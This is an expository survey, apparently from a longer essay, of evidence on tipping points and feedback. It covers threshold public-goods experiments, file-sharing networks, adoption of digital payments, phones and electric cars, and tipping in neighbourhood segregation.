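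In the earlier example of a step benefit, uncertainty removed the jump only when the standard deviation of people's beliefs exceeded about 33 percentage points. Here the limit of 15.8 chips corresponds to a standard deviation of only 4.6 chips, or 3% of the target. The limit is lower because the earlier example had a club benefit, whereas everyone shares the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, so a contributor gains only from the change in probability that their own chip causes. Uncertainty makes that gain small, even though one chip is worth €8 to the group as a whole in the condition with a range of 20.

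Uncertainty about the size of the loss should matter much less. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, the last chip still saves its buyer €15 on average. Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), reports that people still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain.

Groups still bought more chips with an uncertain target than with none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, ran the same game without the €15 loss, which makes it a linear game. Groups then bought 49 chips on average, although 100 would have been best for them, and 42% of the students bought none. The theory predicts no purchases in either game, yet groups bought 28 more chips when there was a target somewhere between 100 and 200.

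Other experiments found a milder effect. In earlier ones, typically with groups of five who couldn't communicate, uncertainty about the target reduced contributions only when the range of possible targets became very wide. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds with rules close to Milinski's, except that a group that missed the target lost 90% of its remaining money for certain. Groups contributed $119 on average when the target was known to be $120, and still contributed $101 when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Dannenberg and colleagues had found almost the same averages, in euros, in *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015).

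Selfish players would have contributed much less. If nobody has contributed yet, giving a dollar cuts a player's chance of losing $36 by 1/240, which is worth 15 cents. Keeping the dollar is worth only 10 cents, because the player will almost certainly lose nine tenths of it. A selfish player therefore gains by contributing at first, but only until the group's total reaches about $11. The best total for the group is $107, close to what the groups actually gave. Players could see over ten rounds whether others were doing their part, which Barrett and Dannenberg's students could not, and this may be why cooperation held up better.

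In two further conditions, Hurlstone and colleagues unexpectedly gave the groups a narrower range for the target after five rounds, to imitate a scientific early warning about a dangerous climate threshold. A vague warning that the target lay between $84 and $156 raised the average total only to $109, which is not a statistically reliable increase. A precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the average to $124. At these averages, a group's chance of meeting the target would be 42% without a warning, 35% with the vague one and 68% with the precise one. The vague warning lowers the chance because it rules out the low targets that a group giving $109 would have met, and contributions rise too little to compensate. So a group that has begun to fall short can recover if the uncertainty becomes small enough, though about a third of such groups would still fail.

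### Unequal members

Real contributors rarely have equal means. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011) in which a computer made three members of each group contribute the maximum in the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing, which left the first three poorer. When the players took over in round 4, the richer members mostly went on giving much less than the poorer ones. Groups avoided the loss far more often when members could announce, in rounds 4 and 7, how much they intended to give by the end. The rich could then signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor could decide to trust them.

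Two other studies examine how players split the cost. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeats Milinski's game at the 90% risk with starting sums from €20 to €60, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. A group that reaches the target has therefore not necessarily shared the cost fairly.

Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, found that inequality can help. Groups of five played ten rounds, and every member lost 10 points in any round where the group's total contribution fell short of a target drawn at random from 16 to 24 units. In some groups, each unit cost its contributor 1 point. In others, it cost three members 1.25 points and two members 0.77. By the same argument that gave 15.8 chips above, an extra unit is worth 10/9,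 or 1.11 points, to its contributor. Equal groups should therefore be able to sustain contributions up to the top of the range, but unequal groups should not, because a unit costs three of their members more than it is worth to them.

The opposite happened. Equal groups missed the target more often than they met it, and their contributions declined over time, as they do in linear games. Unequal groups did much better from the first round. This conflicts with Tavoni's result and with earlier experiments, cited by Feige and colleagues, in which unequal endowments made the target harder to reach. Perhaps differences in cost give members an obvious reason to contribute different amounts, while differences in wealth created by past contributions cause resentment. With eight groups in each condition, chance could also explain part of the disagreement.

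When Feige and colleagues let groups settle everyone's contributions by a binding unanimous vote, the groups almost always succeeded, though unequal costs made agreement slightly harder. Groups with unequal costs preferred a split that left everyone with the same earnings, in which each high-cost member contributed 3.84 units and each low-cost member 6.24. The total cost of reaching 24 units would have been lowest if each high-cost member had contributed 1.34 and each low-cost member 10.

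### Ten rounds in 134 Honduran villages

Unlike these games, the largest experiment said to show two regimes has no target. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, Marios Papamichalis, Nicholas Christakis and Feng Fu describe a linear game that 2,591 villagers in western Honduras played in 2022 and 2023. Between 15 and 20 people took part in most villages. The experimenters divided them at random into groups of five, which stayed together for ten rounds. Players sat apart with tablets and didn't know who was in their group or how many rounds there would be. In each round they received 12 lempiras and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters doubled the contributions and shared them equally, and players then saw the result. They earned between 98 and 290 lempiras in total, in a region where a typical day's cash income is about 50.

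Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, while the number who gave everything stayed near 225. Men gave about 0.6 lempiras more than women, and each additional friend in the village was associated with giving 0.03 lempiras more. Wealth, as measured by food security, made no clear difference.

Papamichalis and colleagues conclude that players split early into a low path and a high one and rarely switched afterwards. They also report a critical mass of about 60% (95% interval 55% to 64%). Once that share of a village's players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round, the village was more likely than not to finish high. They suggest that organisers could bring a community above this level by first winning over its best-connected members.

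A player loses 0.6 lempiras for each lempira they contribute, however much the others give, so the payoffs alone can't produce two regimes. Players would have to care about what others give, and the feedback slope, here how much a player raises their contribution when the others raise theirs by one lempira, would have to exceed 1 at some level of contribution. In the paper's formal model, players instead dislike giving the same as the others gave in the last round, which can make contributions diverge in a uniform group. But when Papamichalis and colleagues fitted this model to the data, this motive was close to zero for about 96% of players.

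### Two paths or a spectrum?

People might instead differ by degree, with each player's giving varying randomly around a usual level. The paper's methods would produce two paths in that case too.

The first piece of evidence is the *drift*, the average change in a player's contribution from one round to the next. It is positive for players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras and negative for those who gave more. Papamichalis and colleagues call 5.75 a tipping point, but contributions move away from a tipping point, and here they move toward 5.75. With two stable levels, the drift would cross zero three times. Chance variation also produces a single crossing, since someone who has just given an unusually large amount will probably give less next time.

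They also fitted a model in which every player is in one of two hidden states, with average contributions of about 4 and 9 lempiras. The estimated probability of staying in the same state from one round to the next is 99.1% for the low state and 97.4% for the high state. The model assumes exactly two states, so it would find two in any data. If people lie along a spectrum, it would still split them into a low and a high group, and it would show little switching because people mostly keep their places on the spectrum. The estimates also depend on the version of the model. A second version in the appendix has staying rates of 76% for the low state and 84% for the high state, which makes the high state the more stable one. In addition, 43% of players crossed the line of 6 lempiras at least twice in ten rounds.

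The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of what a pure spectrum would look like. Differences between players and villages account for 66% of the variation in contributions, and changes from round to round account for the other 34%. If usual levels and chance variations both follow bell curves, nobody reacts to anyone else, and the share of high contributors falls from 59% to 48%, as it did, then 67% of those who started high would also finish high, and about 78% of those who started low would finish low. The actual figures are 69% and 82%. A spectrum with a general decline would therefore produce almost the same persistence in both paths, including the greater persistence of the low one. The estimate is rough because contributions can't go below 0 or above 12.

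The critical mass of 60% has a similar explanation. If 69% of high starters and 18% of low starters finish high wherever they live, half of a village's players will finish high when 62% start high. This figure is within the reported interval and assumes no influence between people. A village's chance of finishing high rises steeply around that point because the outcome is all or nothing, even though the share of high contributors can rise steadily. Players also saw only their own group's results, so other groups in the village couldn't have helped carry them past a threshold.

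Papamichalis and colleagues also sorted the players' ten-round histories into clusters, and two clusters scored best on a standard measure of separation. That measure can't be calculated for a single cluster, so it can't be used to test whether players follow two distinct paths or fall along a spectrum. The low cluster contained 30% of players, but when the researchers resampled villages and repeated the sorting, its share mostly ranged from 30% to 65%. This suggests there is no natural gap at which to divide people.

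If groups had tipped, members of the same group should have become alike in how much they gave. But group membership explains none of the variation in contributions once the model includes differences between players and villages. Estimates of how much more a player gave for each lempira by which the others raised their giving are also inconsistent. They are almost zero in one model, 0.74 lempiras in another, and 1.0 with the method that Papamichalis and colleagues prefer. That method assumes that the others' giving two rounds ago affects a player only through the others' giving in the last round, although players had seen both results. Even an estimate of exactly 1 would not create separate paths to high and low giving, because a group whose members match each other one for one can stay at any level.

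Some evidence does favour the idea that there are two kinds of player. After the third round, the distribution of contributions has two peaks, and its variance grew by nearly a quarter over the session. Fixed personal levels of giving alone would not explain that growth. Neither pattern shows that groups tip. A direct test would compare real groups with artificial ones made by shuffling players from the same village. If tipping occurs, contributions should end up differing more between the real groups than between the artificial ones. A stronger test would secretly assign some players to give generously in the first rounds, much as Centola and colleagues used confederates, and check whether the others still gave more after those players stopped.

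## Field data on services and technologies that improve with use

Field researchers, unlike experimenters, usually see only who adopted and when, and must infer from these records whether people responded to one another. File sharing is a useful first case because a simple model predicts when the service collapses and several teams have measured real networks.

### When a file-sharing network collapses

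In the model by Feldman and colleagues introduced earlier, a user shares files if their generosity exceeds the cost of sharing, 1/x, where x is the share of users who contribute. Suppose that generosity is spread evenly between 0 and a maximum G. The fraction of users whose generosity exceeds 1/x is then 1 − 1/(Gx), and in equilibrium this fraction equals x:

x = 1 − 1/(Gx), or x² − x + 1/G = 0.

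The solutions are

x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4/G).

The larger solution is stable, and the smaller one is the critical share. The feedback slope is 1/(Gx²).

| Maximum generosity G | Critical share | Stable share | Feedback slope at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 11% | 89% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 28% | 72% | 0.38 |
| 4.1 | 42% | 58% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| below 4 | none | none | |

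As G falls from 20 to 4, contributions shrink from 95% to 50%, and any further fall takes them to zero. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), also show the highest stable level of contribution rising towards 100% as G grows and dropping to zero when G is below 4. The table also shows the diminishing returns that Feldman and Chuang describe. Raising G from 4 to 5 adds 22 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds 6.

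This collapse is harder to reverse than any described so far. As fewer users share, each sharer must serve more of the others, and the cost 1/x grows without limit. Zero sharing is therefore stable however large G is, and no common incentive s of fixed size can restart the network. If G fell to 3.9 for long enough and then rose to 20, sharing would recover only if at least 5% of users were still contributing.

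The value of the files does not affect how many users share, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they share. In Loiseau's version, each user gets a benefit of a·x and the total burden of sharing works out at 1 per user, so the average user gains ax − 1. With a = 10, everyone would be better off by 9 if all shared, yet with G = 3.9 nobody shares.

### Penalties for free-riders

Suppose that the network catches each free-rider with probability p and cuts them off. Sharers then have fewer people to serve, which lowers their cost, and free-riders risk losing a service worth a·x. A user shares if their generosity exceeds

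[1 − p(1−x)]/x − p·a·x.

When everyone shares, this hurdle is 1 − pa, which is negative if p is above 1/a, so even the least generous user prefers to share. Loiseau concludes that such a penalty leaves no free-riders and gives the network its best possible performance, a − 1 per user.

That holds for a network in which most people already share. To see what a penalty does from other starting points, take G = 3, at which the network collapses without a penalty, and a = 5:

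| Chance of exclusion p | Critical share | Stable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | only 0% |
| 0.15 | 48% | 79% |
| 0.30 | 31% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | none | 100% |

A high regime first appears when p reaches about 0.13, with 61% of users sharing. At p = 0.3 the threat of exclusion is strong enough to keep everyone sharing, but a network where only 20% share would still collapse, because users lose little by being excluded from such a poor service. The critical share disappears only when exclusion is certain. Only sharers can then get the files, and each sharer serves only other sharers, so the cost of sharing never exceeds 1.

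Penalties do harm when users still don't share, because those users lose a service they value. Penalties also give free-riders a reason to *whitewash*, which means to leave and rejoin under a new identity. A network that can't recognise whitewashers can penalise all newcomers instead. In the 2006 version of their paper, Feldman and colleagues find that this works in many settings and does serious harm only when user turnover is high.

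Jia, Vinkó and colleagues describe private file-sharing communities that warn members who upload too little for what they download, then ban them from downloading or expel them. BitTorrent relies on direct exchange, in which users upload to those who upload to them. According to Feldman and Chuang, one measurement study found more cooperation on BitTorrent than in other file-sharing networks, although another study found that a free-rider could download a file as fast as a contributor. Communities with strict rules also attract people who are willing to share, so high contributions there don't measure the effect of the rules.

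### What measured networks looked like

The model fits the Gnutella figures badly if generosity is spread evenly. It then has no stable level of sharing below 50%, yet about 30% of users shared files in 2000 and 15% in 2005. Stutzbach, Rejaie and Sen (2005), in *Characterizing Unstructured Overlay Topologies in Modern P2P File-Sharing Systems*, counted users with a fast automatic crawler and found that the network still grew from 350,000 to 1.3 million computers in the eleven months to February 2005.

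A different distribution of generosity can explain low but lasting participation. If 15% of users have a generosity above 6.7 and the rest are below 1, exactly 15% share. The others would not share even if everyone else did, so the network cannot reach high participation. Gnutella did depend on a small group of contributors. In August 2000, the 20% of computers that shared the most offered 98% of the files.

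The model also leaves out changes in technology. By 2005 most Gnutella programs had adopted a two-level design in which well-connected computers handled searches for the others. This reduced the traffic from each search. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, nevertheless concluded that growing free-riding was making the network perform worse. A service can gain users while losing quality if people care more about the range of files than about speed, or if the alternatives are worse.

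In the second half of 2000, the proportion of computers on Gnutella that offered files varied between 15% and 40%, falling sharply in September and rebounding in October. Once sharing drops below its critical level, it should keep falling, so these swings look more like movement around a single stable level than tipping.

There is some evidence of feedback between users. Gu, Huang and colleagues find that people on a file-sharing network contribute more when there are more contributors and less when there are more free-riders, which they interpret as reciprocity. The model needs a response in that direction, but its strength matters more, because a feedback slope of 1.3 can produce sharp tipping and a slope of 0.3 cannot. Contributions may also rise together because a popular new album comes out, even if users don't respond to one another.

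### Why adoption records alone can't settle it

Neighbouring users may adopt together because they influence each other, because something such as a price cut affects them all, or because similar people live near one another and have similar friends. Economists call part of the difficulty of telling these causes apart the *reflection problem*, a term Charles Manski introduced in 1993. A group's average behaviour consists of its members' choices, so a correlation between the average and those choices doesn't show which caused the other.

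In the worked example with μ = 1 and σ = 0.45, suppose that 26% of people use a service in one town and 50% in another. A difference of 0.05 in the common incentive s produces this gap if feedback has strength b = 1, while a difference of 0.29 produces it if there is no feedback. A researcher who can't measure s precisely enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.29 can't tell which of these explanations is true.

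The shape of growth over time is also weak evidence of feedback. If a price falls steadily and people's valuations follow a bell curve, adoption starts slowly, speeds up as the price passes the typical valuation and then levels off. Adoption can follow the same S-shaped curve when a service has strong feedback or when people hear about it by word of mouth.

The better studies look for a change that affects the person being studied only through other people's adoption or the value of a connection. The Indian government accidentally created one such change.

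### India's cash shortage

On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that the two largest banknotes were no longer legal money. These notes made up 86.4% of currency in circulation by value, according to the online appendix to the main study of the episode. People could deposit old notes until the end of the year, but banks had too few new ones, and cash remained scarce for some months. The shortage gave shopkeepers a strong reason to accept payment through an electronic wallet, a phone app that holds money, if they could.

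Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023), in *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, use data from a large wallet provider to test whether this shortage had a lasting effect. In the notation used here, the shortage was a brief rise in s. They compare districts that the shortage hit hard with those it hit less hard. New notes reached the public through banks that ran secure local stores of currency, so districts where such banks held a smaller share of deposits received less cash. A national event, such as a government campaign for digital payments, would affect both kinds of district, so it drops out of the comparison. The comparison assumes that the districts would otherwise have developed alike.

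Wallet use rose more in the more exposed districts and stayed higher after cash returned. This persistence alone doesn't establish feedback, because a shopkeeper who has already installed a wallet has no reason to remove it when cash comes back, whatever other shops do. Feedback also predicts that new shops keep joining after the shortage ends, because the shortage increased the number of users, and that the same shock has different effects in different places. Crouzet and colleagues report strong support for two predictions of this kind, that adoption depended on its own history and that it spilled over between neighbouring firms.

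The group with μ = 1, σ = 0.25 and b = 1 shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that one district has s = 0.45 and 2% adoption, another has s = 0.55 and 6% adoption, and a shortage of cash raises s by 0.10 in both:

- In the first district, s rises to 0.55, below the tipping incentive of 0.59. Adoption creeps towards 6% and returns to 2% afterwards.
- In the second, s rises to 0.65, and adoption goes to 12%, 18%, 25%, 34% and 49% over five periods. If the shortage ends after four periods, adoption falls back to 6%, because the critical share at s = 0.55 is 36%. If it ends after five, adoption continues upwards to 98% with ordinary amounts of cash.

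The August 2019 version of the paper reports that each area's response depended heavily on its initial state. The March 2019 version finds that the responses persisted in areas with stronger adoption externalities, where adoption by some people does more to encourage adoption by others. A temporary shock can thus widen the gap between places that were ahead and places that were behind.

Areas that were ahead may also have differed in other ways, such as in the age of their customers. Crouzet, Ghosh and colleagues show in *Demographics and Technology Diffusion* that young Indians are far more likely than older ones to pay by phone, and that shops in districts with younger populations were quicker to accept such payments. Because young people might have moved to the more modern districts, they also predict each district's age structure from its past fertility, which payment apps could not have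 affected. A map of early and late districts could therefore reflect the ages of their residents without any district having tipped.

Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti measure feedback by fitting a model of shops that choose between cash and the wallet. They estimate that adoption would have been 45% lower if shops had gained nothing from one another's adoption, so feedback multiplied adoption by about 1.8. By the earlier formula 1/(1 − n), this corresponds to a feedback slope of 0.45, which amplifies adoption substantially but is too low for a jump. The estimate averages over the whole episode and many districts, so the slope could still have exceeded 1 in some of them. The study gives good evidence of persistence and feedback, but weaker evidence that any district moved between two stable regimes.

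### Waiting for others in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's central bank developed SINPE Móvil, a service that lets people in the country send money to one another by phone. Its use spread without an outside shock like the one in India. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023) study this growth in *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*.

People in the model differ in how much they gain from the app. Each person's gain changes randomly over time and is larger when more people use the app. Joining has a one-off cost, so people compare joining now with joining later. Suppose this cost is 6 and people discount the future by 12% a year. Putting off the cost for a year saves about 0.7. If few of a person's contacts use the app, it may be worth only 0.05 a month, or 0.6 over the year, so the person waits. When their contacts reason the same way, adoption is slow even though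 everyone can see that joining will be worthwhile once their contacts have joined.

People in the Costa Rican paper's model look ahead, as they do in Frankel and Pauzner's. Frankel and Pauzner found a single outcome, but a later version of the Costa Rican paper distinguishes several possible paths from the same starting point and several levels at which adoption can settle. Few people join if they expect others to stay away, and many join if they expect rapid growth.

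To see whether feedback exists in practice, Alvarez and colleagues link the app's records to information about the people around each user. Crouzet notes in comments on the paper that this lets them observe adoption among a person's neighbours, coworkers and relatives. Coworkers may use the app together because they earn similar salaries or because their employer recommends it, so Alvarez and colleagues look for changes in networks that are unrelated to a person's taste for the app. For example, if a factory closes and two similar workers find jobs at firms where different shares of the staff use the app, a later difference in their own use is hard to explain by their preferences. It could still reflect other features of the new firms, such as how they pay their staff.

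This approach shows that people respond to those around them, but it can't show that Costa Rica had two stable levels of adoption, because the country followed only one path. The researchers use a model, with the strength of feedback set, to infer that several paths were possible, and that inference depends on how the model represents people who have not yet joined.

*Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption* (Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) compares SINPE Móvil, Brazil's Pix and Mexico's CoDi, three payment systems that central banks introduced. Pix and SINPE Móvil reached nearly all income groups, while CoDi attracted few users. The paper attributes success to how fast adoption spreads from affluent early users to poorer people, and credits low costs of joining, strong network effects, coordination among banks and early publicity.

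Two successes and a failure are not evidence of a high and a low regime here, because most of the causes on that list are parts of the common incentive s, which differed between the countries. Brazil's central bank, for instance, made the larger banks offer Pix. The comparison would be evidence of two regimes only if similar countries with similar systems had ended up with very different levels of adoption.

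### Mobile phones in Rwanda

Payment studies infer feedback from who joined after whom. Björkegren (2019), in *The Adoption of Network Goods*, instead measures what each connection is worth, using data on nearly every mobile phone subscriber in Rwanda over four and a half years, during which phones spread, prices fell and coverage improved.

Rwandan callers paid for each call by the second, so a person who called a cousin for a minute must have valued that minute at its price or more. Changes in prices and coverage show how much more people call when calls get cheaper or easier, and therefore how much they gain from the calls they make. Adding up these gains over a person's contacts gives the value of owning a phone when a particular set of contacts owns one. The estimate of b therefore varies from person to person and depends on which of their contacts own phones, not on the national adoption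 share.

This removes most of the problem of similar people. Two friends may buy phones in the same month because they have similar incomes, but the method estimates the value of their connection from their later calls, not from when they bought. It assumes that calls made after people joined show what the connection was worth before they joined. It also misses any value that doesn't show up in calls, such as the prestige of owning a phone.

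Björkegren then uses the estimates to model the whole network. Each person buys a phone on the date that suits them best given when their contacts buy, so one person's earlier purchase can bring forward many others. More than one set of purchase dates can meet this condition, so Björkegren calculates the earliest and the latest. In one simulation, requiring the operator to serve rural areas lowered its profits but raised total welfare. Part of the gain from a rural tower goes to people elsewhere, who can now call relatives near it. Although purchases encouraged one another, the records show steady growth as prices fell, with no sign of a jump or a collapse. Nothing in those years made phones less attractive, so the records can't be used to test whether adoption would have lasted if something had.

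Van den Boogaart, Fafchamps and Söderbom also study Rwanda in *Social networks and the diffusion of a new mobile money technology*, where they try to separate the reasons why a service for sending phone credit spreads between friends. A person may start using it by imitation, by learning from users how it works, or because having more users nearby makes it more useful. Each mechanism would produce a different link between a person's network and the timing of their first use. Weekly data from 2005 to 2008 let them compare the same person at different times, which controls for permanent differences between people but not for events that reach a whole circle of friends in the same week.

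Learning can speed up adoption without creating separate regimes of low and high adoption, because people who have learned to use a service don't forget how when others leave. Learning therefore makes low adoption temporary, whereas low adoption caused by a lack of other users can last.

Feedback can also be absent where one might expect it. Ferrali, Grossman and colleagues (2018), in *Peer effects and externalities in technology adoption*, mapped all the social ties in sixteen Ugandan villages where people could use their phones to report problems with public services. People influenced one another's adoption in some villages but not in others. In the paper's model, peer effects help spread technologies that mainly benefit the user, such as farming methods, but innovations that benefit many others can spread less easily. A report about a broken well helps the whole village, including people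 who never report anything, so that benefit gives nobody a reason to join, as with Gnutella's files.

### Electric cars and charging stations

Drivers prefer to buy electric cars where there are public charging stations, and companies prefer to build stations where there are electric cars. This creates feedback even if drivers don't care about other drivers.

Li, Tong, Xing and Zhou (2017), in *The Market for Electric Vehicles*, used quarterly data on 353 American metropolitan areas from 2011 to 2013 to estimate how chargers affect the number of electric cars and how electric cars affect the number of chargers. Environmentally minded cities may have many of both even if neither causes the other, so the researchers needed variables that directly affected only one. For chargers, they used the number of supermarkets, which often have chargers in their car parks, combined with the national growth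 in chargers. For cars, they used petrol prices, which make electric cars more attractive when they rise but shouldn't otherwise affect companies that run chargers.

"The Market for Electric Vehicles: Indirect Network Effects and Policy Design" found that 10% more charging stations raised sales of electric cars by about 8%, and that 10% more electric cars on the road led to about 6% more stations. If sales stay higher long enough for the whole fleet to grow in proportion, 10% more cars lead to 6% more stations, which lead to nearly 5% more cars. The feedback slope in percentage terms is therefore about 0.48, and the loop would eventually almost double the effect of any initial push. Over the three years studied, which is too short for the full effect, the paper attributes about 40% of sales to the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 and about 40% of that increase to feedback.

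A feedback slope of about 0.5 amplifies changes in adoption without causing a jump. But Zhou and Li (2018), in *Technology Adoption and Critical Mass*, estimate that more than half of American metropolitan areas faced a critical-mass constraint, meaning they could remain at low adoption of electric cars although a higher level was also possible. The conclusions differ because an average slope is a poor guide to areas far from the average. Neither study had data on high adoption, because electric cars were a tiny part of the market in those years. Their forecasts of widespread adoption therefore depend on the form of the equations used.

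Norway has since reached that stage. About 96% of the new cars sold there in 2025 were fully electric. Springel (2021), in *Network Externality and Subsidy Structure in Two-Sided Markets*, finds feedback between cars and chargers in Norwegian records from 2010 to 2015, and finds that subsidies for charging stations initially increased sales more than the same amount spent on subsidies for buyers. Norway has also long exempted electric cars from most of the taxes that make other cars expensive. A very large s leads to high adoption with or without feedback, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the market has tipped. Withdrawing the tax advantages would be more informative, because high adoption should continue without them if the market has tipped.

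Two larger countries have withdrawn their incentives for electric cars. The United States ended its federal tax credit on 30 September 2025. Electric cars reached a record of about 10% of new car sales in the three months before the deadline and fell to about 6% in the three months after it. One would not expect such a fall if hysteresis were holding the market in place, but the figures exaggerate the change because many buyers who would otherwise have bought in the autumn hurried to beat the deadline. Chargers also last for years, so if the end of the credit weakens the feedback between cars and charging stations, the effect will appear slowly.

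Germany abruptly ended its purchase bonus for electric cars in December 2023, and registrations of new electric cars fell by about 27% in 2024. In 2025 they rose above their 2023 level, although the general bonus had not returned. The fall is consistent with adoption depending on the subsidy, but the recovery isn't clear evidence that adoption had passed a tipping point. Stricter European limits on carbon dioxide emissions from new cars took effect in 2025, and manufacturers brought out cheaper electric models to meet them. These changes raised s for everyone, much as the bonus had, so we can't tell from the recovery how much buyers responded to the cars and chargers already on the road.

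## Field data on neighbourhoods, customs and crowds

Germany has only one market for electric cars, so researchers can't compare it with similar markets that received a slightly smaller push. Neighbourhoods and villages allow such comparisons, because American cities contain tens of thousands of neighbourhoods and a custom can exist in hundreds of villages at once. If small differences between these groups lead to very different outcomes, the data should show a jump or a gap in those outcomes.

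### A jump in white population growth

In Schelling's account of segregation, white residents differ in how many minority neighbours they accept, and each departure raises the minority share for those who remain. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, by David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein, tests this account with American census data from 1970 to 2000. In their model, white and minority families bid for a fixed number of homes. As minority demand grows, the minority share rises gradually until the mixed equilibrium disappears, and the neighbourhood then moves to 100% minority.

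Card and colleagues define the tipping point as the share at which the mixed equilibrium disappears. It corresponds to the 17% in the worked example, where the low regime ends, so it is not strictly a critical share, although people often call it one. Card and colleagues prefer this definition because it explains why neighbourhoods exist just below the tipping point. If the tipping point were an unstable equilibrium, neighbourhoods on either side would move away from it.

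Their data cover 36,000 to 40,000 census tracts in each decade, with about 4,000 residents per tract, in just over 100 metropolitan areas. For each tract, they calculate the ten-year change in the number of white residents as a percentage of the tract's initial population, and check whether this figure drops suddenly at some initial minority share.

Nobody knows in advance the minority share at which a neighbourhood tips, and it may differ between cities. Card and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One method tries every minority share below 50% as the tipping point and keeps the one that best divides a city's tracts into a group with high white growth and a group with low white growth. The other looks for the minority share at which a tract's white population grows at the city's average rate, since growth should be above average before the tipping point and below average after it. The two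 estimates are within one percentage point of each other in about a third of cities.

Searching data for the largest break and then measuring it in the same data produces apparent jumps even where there are none. Card and colleagues therefore located each city's tipping point with a random two thirds of its tracts and measured the jump with the remaining third. They also let white population growth vary smoothly with a tract's minority share and controlled for income, unemployment and housing.

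White population growth was 12 percentage points lower just above the tipping point in the 1970s, 14 points lower in the 1980s and 7 points lower in the 1990s. The average tipping point rose from a minority share of 12% to 14%. In elementary schools, white enrolment growth dropped by 7 points at the tipping point in the 1990s. Pittsburgh in the 1980s was an exception, where white population growth varied smoothly with minority share, without a jump. Tipping points were higher where white residents expressed more tolerant views in surveys. Other things being equal, San Diego's tipping point was estimated to be about 7.5 points higher than Memphis's.

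The jump consisted largely of slower growth. In the 1990s, tracts with open land that were above the tipping point gained fewer white residents and few extra minority residents, and builders added fewer homes there. Minority residents replaced white residents only in the quarter of tracts with the least open land, where white growth was 4.7 points lower above the tipping point and minority growth was 4.7 points higher. As the model predicts, rents did not change sharply at the tipping point.

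Card and colleagues also accept a steep slope near the tipping point as evidence of tipping, because neighbourhoods within a city may tip at slightly different shares. That is reasonable, but amplification without a jump would produce the same slope.

### The whole curve

Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census database and reached the opposite conclusion. He estimated how a neighbourhood's white share changes from every initial level, which in effect traces the best-response curve. If there is a tipping point in the middle of the range, neighbourhoods above it should become whiter and those below it less white.

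Easterly fitted a flexible curve relating the change in white share from 1970 to 2000 to the initial white share in about 41,000 tracts. The whitest tracts had the largest falls, and the curve had no tipping point in the middle. When he let the curve shift up or down for each of 202 metropolitan areas, only Johnson City, Tennessee, had a tipping point. The white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in nearly 10% of tracts, but he attributed most of this change to white families moving from central cities and inner suburbs to outer suburbs.

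Taken literally, his curve implies that 18% of white residents would leave if a single nonwhite person moved in. Easterly thinks it more likely that something else lowered the white share everywhere. The nonwhite population of these areas nearly tripled over the period while the white population grew by 15%, and in very white neighbourhoods the white share had little room to rise.

This national trend explains part of the disagreement, because Card and colleagues compare each tract with its own city's average. Easterly's method also blurs jumps that occur at 5% in one city and 20% in another. The two papers also measure different things. The 7-point jump of the 1990s is in white population growth, and the corresponding jump in the minority share is only 3.4 points.

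In *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?*, the three economists later narrowed their claim, finding that tipping is one-sided. Neighbourhoods below the threshold attract both white and minority residents and can stay mixed, and only those above it change rapidly. Easterly's finding that very white neighbourhoods did not become whiter therefore counts against Schelling's two-sided model but not against the one-sided model.

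Easterly's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a local jump is necessary for tipping but does not show where a neighbourhood ends up. If groups of white residents have different thresholds, a neighbourhood can pass a tipping point and settle at a slightly lower white share, far from the wholesale flight that "tipping" suggests. Easterly also suspected that tipping might better describe the decades before 1970. Kollmann, Marsiglio and Suardi (2018) applied the method of Card and colleagues to six cities in the 1930s and again from 1970 to 2010, and found that white flight was largest in the 1970s.

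### Leaving or never arriving

White growth can differ on either side of a tipping point because white families leave tracts above it or because they move into tracts below it. Davis, Easton and Thies (2025) argue in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* that most of the gap came from white families moving in. Chicago in the 1970s had been the most striking case, with white growth dropping about 30 points at a minority share of 5.7%. Davis and colleagues trace this drop to white families moving into thinly populated suburban tracts that started with few minority residents.

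The 2024 draft applied newer statistical methods and excluded tracts whose population grew by more than 60% in a decade, on the reasoning that tipping is about departures, so the jump should remain without fast-growing tracts. All the jumps shrank to precisely estimated zeros. The 2025 version makes the milder claim that tipping effects are small or insignificant in urban areas far from minority clusters, and that near those clusters they average less than half the size found earlier.

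The milder claim is easier to defend. A cap on growth excludes tracts because of what happened to them afterwards. If most of the excluded tracts lay below the tipping point, as in Chicago, leaving them out narrows the gap whatever its cause. Suburban building also cannot explain why minority residents replaced white ones in tracts with almost no open land.

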